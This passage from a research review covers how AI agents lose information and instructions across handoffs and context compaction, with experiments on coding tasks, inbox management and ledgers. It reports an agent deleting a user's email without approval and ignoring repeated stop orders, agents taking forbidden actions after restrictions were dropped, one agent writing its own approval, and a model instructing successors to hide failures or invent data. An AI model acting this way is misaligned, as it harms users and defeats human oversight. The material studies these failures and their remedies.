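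The two groups also found the same games hard. Across games, the areas under their learning curves had a correlation of 0.87. That doesn't show that they learned equally fast, since the correlation would be just as high if every chain had taken twice as long.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The solo players came from a separate study and had unlimited lives, which may have made them more willing to experiment. They could also restart from the level they had reached, while each new player in a chain began at the first level. Starting over should have put the chains at a disadvantage, so their performance is more impressive.

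Several differences could explain why people lost less than the models did. Tessler and colleagues set no 300-character limit, and the typical message grew from two sentences to six. Each player had two lives to learn from. The text box already contained the inherited message, so good advice often stayed in it even when a player did badly. The prefilled text box probably isn't the main reason, because asking GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note raised its score by only 0.33 marks. The games may also have been easier to work out. People learned the basics of many of them within two lives, and the models also lost almost nothing on worlds they could solve that quickly.

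Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, repeated the human experiment with software agents that infer a game's rules and use a language model to write advice. Over ten generations with two lives each, the agents improved in every game that the first generation hadn't already mastered. In two games, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One of these games has two workable strategies, and a message describing only one could steer later players away from the other.

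### Interrupted coding tasks

In the hidden worlds, an agent leaves the next one only its note, whereas an agent that takes over a half-written program also gets the files.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points during 75 software repairs and had another agent take over. The successor always received the changed files. It also received either nothing else, the full log of the earlier work, free-form notes, or notes with fixed headings such as what had failed and what remained uncertain. These are the shares of tasks solved:

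| Successor | Files only | Files and full log | Files and free-form notes | Files and structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 51.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 44.2% | 43.6% |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 43.6% | 44.8% |

Replacing the log with free-form notes lowered performance by 1 to 6 points. Structured notes were no better overall, which fits Yibo Liu's finding that the form of a note matters less than what the writer knows. The effect on the amount of work was larger. With only the files, successors repeated tests and tried to work out why the code had changed. The full log reduced the median number of steps by 57% to 59%, and notes reduced it by 20% to 46%.

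These solve rates make the handoffs look easier than they were, because in 61 of the 181 cases the program already worked and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. In the 110 cases where the task was simply unfinished, successors given only the files solved 14% to 24%, and those given the best kind of handoff solved only 24% to 28%.

More history isn't always better, though. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched between a weaker and a stronger model partway through software repairs, again keeping the files. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with Sol:

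| What the second model received | Haiku, then Opus | Luna, then Sol | Opus, then Haiku | Sol, then Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and full history | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Files and first model's summary | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Files only | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| *Second model working alone from the start* | 79.2% | 83.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |

A weaker model did better when it had the stronger model's history. The weaker model's history lowered a stronger model's score, by 12 points in Sol's case, and the stronger model did best when it started the task from scratch. Telling Opus that another model had done the earlier work raised its score by only about 1 point. Yibo Liu's finding that a change of agent causes no loss therefore applies to agents running the same model, and may not extend to an organization whose members differ in ability.

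The content of the history probably also matters. A coding history is full of the first model's theories and failed attempts, which could mislead a better model. When Ganz and colleagues repeated the switch on difficult web searches, where the history is mostly evidence, Sol took over Luna's full history and did almost as well as when it worked alone. The records in Yibo Liu's experiment contained screens and actions but none of the earlier players' reasoning, which may be why GPT-6 Astra's fresh agents did slightly better than the one that remembered everything it had thought. Likewise, an engineer who takes over a half-diagnosed pump fault might do best to read the pressure log before the previous engineer's theory.

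## Instructions lost when a long session is summarized

In February 2026, an AI agent started deleting the email of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Her instruction was short and clear, unlike the rules that the agents in Yibo Liu's games had only half understood and failed to pass on. By her account, the agent lost the instruction when a long session triggered compaction.

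### The inbox incident

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that can manage a user's email. Fortune (2026) reports that Yue had tested it safely for weeks on a small trial inbox. She then asked it to go through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In a February 23 post that Willison reproduces, Yue wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction.

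The agent began deleting old email in bulk. Yue's screenshots show that she asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing and told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to its host computer and ended the processes. When she asked the agent what had happened, it replied that she had a right to be upset and added her request to a memory file as a permanent rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

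Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only a reported attempt to delete emails and attributes the explanation about compaction to Yue. Compaction can't explain why the agent continued after three new orders to stop.

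### Testing whether instructions survive

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it, and a scripted user sent a message such as "Keep going" that approved no deletions.

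The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, it deleted email in 30 of 100 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived (8%). These figures are rough because the researchers made only 20 summaries and continued from each one five times.

When the scripted user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, the agent itself wrote something like an approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the problem in this test, but not all of it.

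Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different instructions into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. The summarizing methods they tested kept only 17% of the instructions on average. With histories of 100,000 tokens, the model-written summaries averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens, so they had to leave out nearly everything. Instructions near the start, where users often state their rules, were lost most often. One summarizer kept 36% of instructions placed at the start of a tool-using session, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those at the end.

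The chats were an unusually hard case because each one joined about 128 separate conversations. A summarizer could easily treat an instruction from the first conversation as out of date, even though it was meant to apply for the rest of the session. But the methods also did poorly on real material, where none kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in requests for software fixes.

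*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that omitting a rule from the summary causes models to break it. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and later made a request that would break it. With the full history in context, no model broke the rule. After the history was summarized once, the models broke it 30% of the time. Chen also edited the summary by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted the rule and in none when Chen put it back.

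The model that wrote the summary affected how often rules were broken more than the model that read it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's.

### Newer models and real coding sessions

Better summarizers lose fewer instructions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. They explicitly prompted the summarizer to include constraints that should persist. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex still omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

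Repeated compaction lost more rules, with an average of 0.92 missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. About 36% of the rules survived all ten compactions, compared with the roughly 3% that would have survived if each compaction had dropped rules at the same rate as the first. A rule that gets into the first summary seems to have a good chance of surviving later ones, much like the facts in Yibo Liu's notes.

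Some agents cheated on this task, but they began before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't be what started it.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions and found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, far more than summaries kept in Wang and colleagues' tests. Summaries dropped only 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch.

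### A firm stop that becomes a remark

A summary can also mention a restriction without making clear that it is binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues studied office tasks in which an action needed an approval that nobody had given. One agent identified the problem, a second step turned its finding into a handoff, and another agent decided what to do using only the handoff. In one example, the handoff described a missing security approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up a deadline, and the next agent tried to send the document.

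The study covers 1,296 runs with six model configurations. In every run the first agent had correctly identified the restriction, and the true permissions never changed. These are some of the results:

| Form of the handoff | Restriction weakened or lost | Next agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction passed on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened, keeping its structure | 27.8% | 0% |
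| Shortened over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeatedly described as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left for someone else to settle | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Replaced by a similar past case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Agents took the most forbidden actions when the approval was left for someone else to settle, though shortening over several steps damaged more handoffs. Perhaps an agent is more willing to go ahead when someone else seems to be handling the approval.

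The researchers deliberately set up each kind of distortion, and they told the final agent to trust the handoff and proceed despite mere caveats. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once a requirement has become a caveat, but its rates don't measure how often ordinary handoffs go wrong.

Handoffs can also lose plain technical details. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), models built AI agents for simulated businesses. A planning agent interviewed the customer and wrote instructions for a coding agent, which had no access to the interview. In 29 of 292 builds, the planner had the name of the data field that would contain attached documents but did not pass it on. One coding agent guessed three other names, so the finished program never read the contracts it had to review.

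All 29 cases came from the 126 builds that had to handle attachments. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name, while the much weaker GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18 such builds. The researchers also ran three of the models in their developers' own coding tools, where the agent that read the specification could write the code itself. None of those 54 builds failed to read attachments. This supports the case for a single agent, although the strongest models also kept the name through the handoff.

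### Why prohibitions are easy to lose

A test with one real attachment would have exposed the missing field name, and if a summary omits a feature, the tests may fail or the user may notice. A missing prohibition usually causes no such failure. If the summary leaves out "don't touch the billing code", everything keeps working, and the agent has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

A prohibition also seldom matters to the agent's current step. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a rule about what to avoid. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a compaction failure from a real run in which the agent had just finished editing one file and had to leave a second one alone. The agent can reread the first file to see the finished edit, but it can't tell from the second file that there is a rule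 against changing it.

Prohibitions can weaken even without compaction. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), Mistral Large 3 obeyed prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5 of a conversation and 20% at turn 25, but always included the required lines in its answers. One explanation is that each required line becomes an example for the next answer, while obeying a prohibition leaves no example to follow. A context window of 1 million tokens would avoid the compaction because it could hold Wang and colleagues' whole inbox six times over, but the agent might still stop following the instruction.

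### Harms that need no bad intent

A lost instruction is enough to cause harm when the forbidden action is otherwise a normal, helpful step. Chen's results show the difference between these actions and ones that models tend to refuse anyway. This table gives the increase in the rate of forbidden actions after compaction, averaged over seven models:

| Forbidden action | Increase (percentage points) |
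|---|---|
| Sending an email in a language other than English | 67 |
| Emailing someone outside the company | 62 |
| Sending a status report through the wrong channel | 43 |
| Spending more than $100 | 43 |
| Making a database change outside the approved region | 33 |
| Deleting a live database | 14 |
| Reading a secret access key | 10 |
| Disclosing a customer's social security number | 0 |
| Turning off audit logs | 0 |

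The first five are ordinary office work that only a local rule forbids. Models have learned in training to avoid most of the last four, so they depend less on a rule for those. Deleting email, publishing a draft early and sharing a contract with an outside lawyer belong with the first five. So does starting a pump in a chemical plant, which is routine unless a maintenance crew has the pipe open. In these cases, how serious the harm is depends on what the agent's tools can do, and the agent need not have a bad motive.

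Some failures involve more than omitting information from a summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) reports that OpenAI found summaries from training runs in which a model wrote instructions for its successor to hide failures or invent missing data.

### Keeping the instruction

The simplest remedy is to keep standing instructions outside the summary and add them back, word for word, after every compaction. In Chen's tests, this reduced rule-breaking from 30% to zero and added about 47 tokens. The program never summarizes the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, so rules placed there were equally safe. Rules in ordinary memory entries were less safe because the program summarized them with everything else. A memory file like the one Yue's agent updated therefore helps only if the program reloads it after compaction.

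Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list, which kept 90% to 95% of the instructions. When models chose between two answers, only one of which followed the instruction, they picked that one 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, which is little better than guessing. Telling the summarizer to look for such instructions worked less well, and kept fewer than 40% of them in the long chats.

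As the researchers describe it, though, the list only grows. "Don't act until I tell you to" should stop applying once the user gives approval, and an agent that still saw it might refuse to do approved work. A practical system would also need to record when each instruction ends.

Adding fixed fields to a handoff addresses the problem of a firm instruction to stop becoming a mere remark. Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and added four fields: a label marking the action as one that must stop, the missing requirement, who can approve the action, and what the agent may do instead. The next agent's rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Most of the effect came from the stop label. In a related test, adding the label alone reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing requirement left them at 73.4%.

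Fixed headings did little for the notes in the coding handoffs, but the writer of a restriction already knows exactly what to put in each field. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to a whole project, rebuilding an engineering agent's context at each step from files with a fixed structure. The system passed 16 of 18 runs, but the runs did not test prohibitions.

Both remedies still rely on the model to obey what it reads. Software can instead block an action until a person approves it. Wang and colleagues' deletion tool had no such block. If it had, the agent could not have deleted anything without approval in either the 30 sessions or the 13, whatever its summary contained. This is an inference from how a block works, since none of these experiments tested one. Sun and colleagues' "permission lookup" also reduced forbidden actions to zero, but it only showed the model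 text.

A block would also protect against the opposite error, an approval that exists only in the summary. Chu found that about 1.3% of summaries by the small model gpt-oss-20b listed an action as approved when nobody had approved it or somebody had withdrawn the approval. Replacing these false approvals with neutral text reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. Adding the true permissions to the summary only partly overrode a false approval that Chu had planted. Agents tend to accept summary entries as true. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the action that caused the failure came directly from a summary entry in 29 of 35 failed runs.

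A program can easily block deletions, payments and outside email, but "discuss the design with me before you write any code" is harder to enforce because the program would have to determine what counts as a discussion. Instructions about how to work therefore still have to stay in the context, and they were among those that summaries dropped most often.

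## A ledger task that compares one long context with several short ones

Handoffs can lose facts, rules and instructions, but an agent that never hands off has to work in an ever longer context. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, expressed the harm from each in the same unit and used this to predict when several short contexts would do better than one long one. They tested the prediction on a bookkeeping task, where splitting the work gave better results at every length they tried. However, they used one small model, and the handoff notes were unusually easy to write.

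### Proofs that one agent is at least as good as a team

Researchers disagree about whether to divide work among several agents, and both sides have proofs. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compare an agent that has the full context *C* with a team whose final answer depends only on messages *M* written from *C*. If *Y* is the right answer, the mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. A standard result called the data processing inequality gives

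$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

An agent with the full context could write the team's messages itself, ignore everything else, and answer exactly as the team would, so its lowest achievable error rate can't be higher than the team's. This assumes the best possible use of the context, and a real model may fall well short of that.

Tran and Kiela also tested four models on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The single agent and the teams had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps, other agents worked on them in order, and a last agent wrote the answer. In the debate team, two agents answered and criticized each other. These are the average accuracies:

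| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent did best on average at every limit except the smallest, although its lead over the debate team had almost disappeared at 10,000 tokens. When the researchers masked or replaced 30% of the context's tokens at random, the single agent still beat the sequential team, but at 70% it lost. It stayed ahead when they instead added irrelevant sentences on similar subjects, which is closer to what happens in a long context.

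Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general result. However a network of agents passes messages, it can't outperform an ideal decision maker who has all the same information. They also show how the losses build up in a relay. Let *M*₀ be the full record and let each later message *M*ⱼ depend only on the one before it. If the last of *n* agents reports a probability for each possible answer, and a standard logarithmic rule scores the report, the loss is

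$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} I(Y; M_{j-1} \mid M_j)$$

Each term is the information about the answer that was in one message but not in the next. No term can be negative, so a relay can't recover lost information unless new information enters.

In their test, GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly on its own, 41.2% through a relay of two agents, and 22.5% through a relay of five, which is slightly worse than guessing among four options. A relay of three scored 43.5%, but this rose to 75.2% when the agents passed on probabilities for the answers. The proof shows only that passing messages can't produce a gain. It doesn't explain such large losses, because a message that repeated the question would have lost nothing.

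A team can still outperform a single agent by obtaining information the agent lacks. In another of Ao and colleagues' tests, access to a lookup tool raised accuracy on questions about an artificial knowledge base from 24.3% to 82.7%. They warn that many reported gains from teamwork may come from such extra information.

### A million steps without an error

The best-known result in favor of splitting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks require 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks.

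Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh agent running GPT-4.1-mini. The agent saw the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. Several agents tried each move independently. The program discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and all wrong attempts agree with one another, the chance of accepting the right move with a lead of *k* votes is

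$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a million moves without voting would contain about 1,000 errors. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers the error rate per move to about 1 in a billion, which gives about a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error, as the real system did.

A short computer program can solve this puzzle perfectly, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They gave the models a clear plan to test whether the models could follow it for a very long time. They leave open whether most important problems can be divided into steps this simple. The puzzle also makes handoffs easy, since the next agent needs only the positions of the 20 disks.

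Anchan and Sen discuss another proof, by Bohan Tang and colleagues, that a team's relative advantage grows without limit as tasks get longer. In that proof, several agents answer every step independently, and the extra attempts carry no penalty. The agents never hand anything to one another, and the single agent doesn't get worse as its context fills. The proof therefore concerns the value of repeated attempts and has little to do with dividing a long context.

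According to Anchan and Sen, the two sides reach different conclusions partly because they hold different things fixed. The proofs in favor of one agent apply to an agent that uses its context equally well however full it is. *PACE* (2026) makes the same point about Tran and Kiela's result, which also requires both sides to have the same number of reasoning tokens. Meyerson and colleagues' agents have very short contexts and pass on the complete state of the puzzle. Neither case shows what to do when a long context lowers accuracy and a summary loses information.

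### Attention tax and handoff tax

Anchan and Sen's theory covers tasks that consist of *L* steps, every one of which has to succeed. The task description takes up *c*₀ tokens and each step adds *k* more, so a single agent has *c*₀ + *kt* tokens in its context at step *t*. The chance that a step fails, ε(*c*), depends on the number of tokens in the context, *c*. They convert this chance into a loss:

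$$g(c) = -\ln\left(1 - \varepsilon(c)\right)$$

For small failure rates, the loss is almost the same as the rate. A 1% chance of failure is a loss of 0.01005 nats. The advantage of this unit is that losses add up, while probabilities of success have to be multiplied. If steps fail independently, the chance that a single agent completes the task is

$$P(\text{success}) = \exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{L} g(c_0 + kt)\right)$$

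Now suppose that a fresh agent takes over after every step and starts from a note of *s* tokens. It always has *c*₀ + *s* + *k* tokens in its context. The attention tax at step *t* is the extra loss that the single agent incurs because its context is longer:

$$a_t = g(c_0 + kt) - g(c_0 + s + k)$$

The handoff tax, *h*, is the extra loss from starting with the note instead of the full record, after subtracting the benefit of the shorter context. (Ganz and colleagues used the same name for a different cost, that of one model continuing another's work.) Over the whole task, splitting improves on the single agent by

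$$D(L) = \sum_{t=2}^{L} (a_t - h)$$

The sum starts at the second step because the first agent needs no note. If the failure rate doesn't depend on context length, the attention tax is zero and handoffs only do harm. The proofs for a single agent describe this case. If the failure rate keeps rising with context length, the attention tax eventually exceeds the handoff tax, and splitting the task works better when it is long enough.

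The same formulas apply when one agent clears its context and continues from its own note. The most that one context has to hold at any time matters, not the total across contexts. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) also argues this.

### Working out the crossover

The crossover depth is the number of steps at which splitting starts to win. It has a simple formula if the loss rises in a straight line, so that *g*(*c*) = *g*₀ + λ*c*. The attention tax is then λ(*k*(*t* − 1) − *s*), and adding it up gives

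$$D(L) = (L-1)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda k L - \lambda s - h\right)$$

This is positive when

$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The task description is 1,000 tokens long, each transaction adds 400 tokens, and each note is 300 tokens long. The loss starts at *g*₀ = 0.002 and rises by λ = 0.000005 per token, and the handoff tax is 0.02 nats. With these invented but plausible figures, a fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions, while the single agent's failure rate reaches 5% at the 22nd transaction and 19% at the 100th.

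The formula gives 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5, so splitting becomes better at 22 transactions. The attention tax already exceeds the handoff tax at the 12th transaction, but the earlier handoffs added more tax than they avoided, and it takes until the 22nd to make up the difference.

Handing off after every transaction is wasteful, though. If each agent handles *m* transactions of a long ledger, the part of the loss per transaction that depends on *m* is roughly λ*km*/2 for the growing context plus *h*/*m* for the handoff. The total is smallest when the two are equal:

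$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{0.002}} \approx 4.5$$

With the same figures, a ledger of 100 transactions gives these results:

| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Loss from steps (nats) | Loss from handoffs (nats) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1.05 | 1.98 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 19 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.94 | 0.18 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 2.92 | 0.08 | 5.0% |
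| 50 | 1 | 5.88 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 10.80 | 0 | 0.002% |

With five transactions per agent, splitting the ledger starts to outperform using one long context at 8 transactions instead of 22. The crossover therefore depends on how the work is split as well as on the two taxes.

The theory also explains why Meyerson and colleagues needed a complete handoff. A handoff tax of 0.00001 nats would cut the chance of success over a million steps to about 1 in 36,000, no matter how reliable the voting was.

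### Right answers without the answer line

Before the ledger experiment, Anchan and Sen ran a pilot to see how one model's failure rate changes with context length. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a small model, 100 arithmetic problems with six operations each. Between the instructions and each problem, they inserted up to about 63,000 tokens of prose that contained no digits. At the top of the prompt, they told the model to end its response with a line that started with "ANSWER:" and gave the number. The model tried each problem twice at each length.

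| Context (tokens) | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

The model's arithmetic was about as good with 63,000 tokens of context as with 107, but it followed the instruction about the answer line less often as the context grew. At the longest length, 51 responses lacked the line, though 47 of them still had the right number. Repeating the instruction next to the problem might have helped, but Anchan and Sen didn't test this.

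Whether to split this task depends on what counts as a failure. If only the number matters, the pilot found no attention tax that splitting could reduce. If a program rejects responses without an answer line, the attention tax is large. In that case, with steps of 400 tokens and an assumed handoff tax of 0.02 nats, splitting after every step would start to outperform a single long context at 103 steps.

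### One context against several on the same ledgers

In the main experiment, gpt-oss-20b kept a running balance that started at 50,000. The transactions were deposits, withdrawals, fees, holds, releases and reversals. A hold sets money aside, and a release returns it 3 to 12 transactions later. A reversal cancels a deposit or withdrawal made 3 to 12 transactions earlier. Releases and reversals identify the earlier transaction but not its amount, so the agent has to find the amount in its context or its note. Administrative text padded each transaction to about 400 tokens.

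The single agent handled the whole ledger in one growing conversation. In the split version, each agent handled five transactions, then wrote a note of up to about 300 tokens. Each agent was instructed to include the balance, every open hold, and the name and amount of each of the last twelve transactions. Both versions worked through the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths.

The single agent's failure rate rose steeply with the length of its context. The right-hand column excludes fees, because a fee is a percentage of the balance and will be wrong if an earlier mistake made the balance wrong. It also excludes responses that reached the 512-token limit.

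| Context (tokens) | Failures per step | Without fees and cut-off responses |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 11.2% | 5.9% |
| 13,000 to 16,000 | 18.5% | 10.4% |
| 20,000 to 25,000 | 29.4% | 17.4% |
| 30,000 to 36,000 | 59.8% | 45.2% |
| 36,000 to 45,000 | 70.7% | 59.9% |

The model was failing on most steps with only about a third of its roughly 131,000-token window in use. Length alone probably didn't cause this, since 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose had not affected its arithmetic in the pilot. Every transaction in a long ledger adds another amount that the agent could confuse with the right one, much as competing sentences drew attention away from the evidence in earlier experiments. The context also fills up with the agent's own mistakes, which can lead to more. The attention tax measured here includes all of these effects.

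To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen used a separate set of 100 ledgers. They had an agent handle 12 transactions, then ran the next five twice, once with the full history and once from a note. Excluding fees, the failure rate was 5.2% with the history and 2.0% with the note, so this comparison showed no handoff loss.

The handoff tax takes into account that the note also shortened the context, from an average of 6,200 tokens to 1,600. From the single agent's failure rates, Anchan and Sen calculated that this should have saved 0.172 nats over the five transactions, of which an average of 4.41 were not fees. The actual saving was slightly smaller:

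$$h = 4.41 \times \left(-\ln 0.980 + \ln 0.948\right) + 0.172 \approx 0.026$$

One note in 100 also got the balance wrong, which adds about 0.010 and brings the handoff tax to 0.036 nats. From these measurements, they predicted that splitting would start to do better at 10 transactions and calculated how often each version should succeed. A ledger counted as a success if the agent got every non-fee transaction right and every note carried the balance forward unchanged.

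| Transactions | One context, predicted | One context, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

Splitting the task across several short contexts worked better than using one long context at all three lengths. It also worked better when a ledger only had to end with exactly the right balance, succeeding on 64% of ledgers versus 49% with 20 transactions, 18% versus 4% with 50, and 10% versus 0% with 100. With 100 transactions, the split version read a tenth as many tokens as the single agent, because the single agent had to reread its growing context at every step.

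An organization wouldn't accept either version for long ledgers. Voting on each transaction, as in the Towers of Hanoi task, might prevent many of the errors. But if the handoff tax really is 0.036 nats, 19 handoffs alone would limit the success rate to about 50%. Ordinary software could record the balance and the open holds exactly, so no model would need to write the notes.

### What the result depends on

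The theory did well for such a simple one, since every prediction was within 9 percentage points of the result. Its inputs came only from the single agent's runs and the separate handoff test, not the split version's scores. However, Anchan and Sen chose their method of analysis after all the runs were complete, having first tried another. A test on new ledgers with the method fixed in advance would be stronger.

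The shortest ledgers had 20 transactions, twice the predicted crossover, so the experiment also didn't test whether one context does better on ledgers below it. The estimate of the handoff tax is too uncertain to settle this, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18 nats. If the true value is zero, splitting would help at almost any length. The data fit a theory with two competing effects and the simpler idea that this model always benefits from a fresh context equally well.

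Part of the benefit may come from writing the notes. Every five transactions, the split version restated the balance, the open holds and the recent amounts, which the single agent never did. Anchan and Sen could have tested this by having the single agent write the same notes while keeping its history. If it had then done as well as the split version, the fresh contexts would not have been the cause.

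The notes were very easy to write because no release or reversal reached back more than 12 transactions, and each agent had instructions to list the last 12. Yibo Liu's agents had no such list to follow, and most of their loss came from compressing the record repeatedly. Anchan and Sen's theory assumes the same loss at every handoff, so it would need changing to describe work in which losses compound.

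A larger model would probably have a lower attention tax. If the loss in the invented example rose a tenth as fast with length, the crossover would move from 22 transactions to 202. But a larger model would probably also write better notes, and if the handoff tax fell to a tenth too, the crossover would return to 22. In that case, better models would complete more ledgers either way, but the choice between one context and several would stay the same. The choice for current models depends on which tax has fallen faster, and Anchan and Sen measured both only for gpt-oss-20b.

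### Where to split and what to pass on

Other comparisons suggest that splitting helps when the work divides naturally. Anchan and Sen describe a study by Prathyusha Jwalapuram and colleagues that included a task with long price tables and the transactions of several investors. Experts designed a system that gave each investor separate agents, and GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. Six systems that organized their own agents gained at most 6.6 points on the same task. The expert design used fixed code to coordinate the agents, so the shorter contexts may not explain the whole gain. GPT-4o gained only half a point, probably because it couldn't do the individual steps reliably even in a short context.

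Sometimes the main benefit of splitting work among agents is lower cost. In *RobotUse* (2026), a system that divided robot tasks among separate agents succeeded in 54 of 120 attempts, compared with 49 for a single agent that did everything in one conversation. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the split system cost less than half as much. It used about 597,000 tokens per attempt, while the single agent used 2.9 million.

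A longer note can reduce the handoff tax, but it takes up space in the next context. According to the theory, a note should grow until another token adds as much loss by taking up attention as it prevents by preserving information. Anchan and Sen's notes were probably still too short. Lengthening them from 137 to 183 tokens prevented about 0.0011 nats of loss per added token, and going on to 255 prevented about 0.00015, while the attention each added token took up increased loss by only about 0.00004 nats over five transactions. These estimates are as uncertain as the handoff tax. *TeamGym* (2026) found a clearer limit in a test where each agent in a team had different information. The success rate rose from 55.3% to 78.6% as the agents' messages grew from 32 to 128 tokens, but didn't improve further at 256.

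Another approach is to pass on a short note and keep the evidence behind it available. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) tested this on 150 software repairs. The agent's context held a short summary of the current state, and earlier actions and results could be brought back when they became relevant. Bringing back this evidence raised the success rate from 80.0% to 86.9% with almost no change in tokens used. A November revision of Ao and colleagues' paper studies a similar arrangement mathematically, with a coordinator that can reread the original records before it completes a plan. It concludes that a good report should be judged partly by how much work it takes to resolve the cases it leaves open.

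## Hospital shift changes and industrial control rooms

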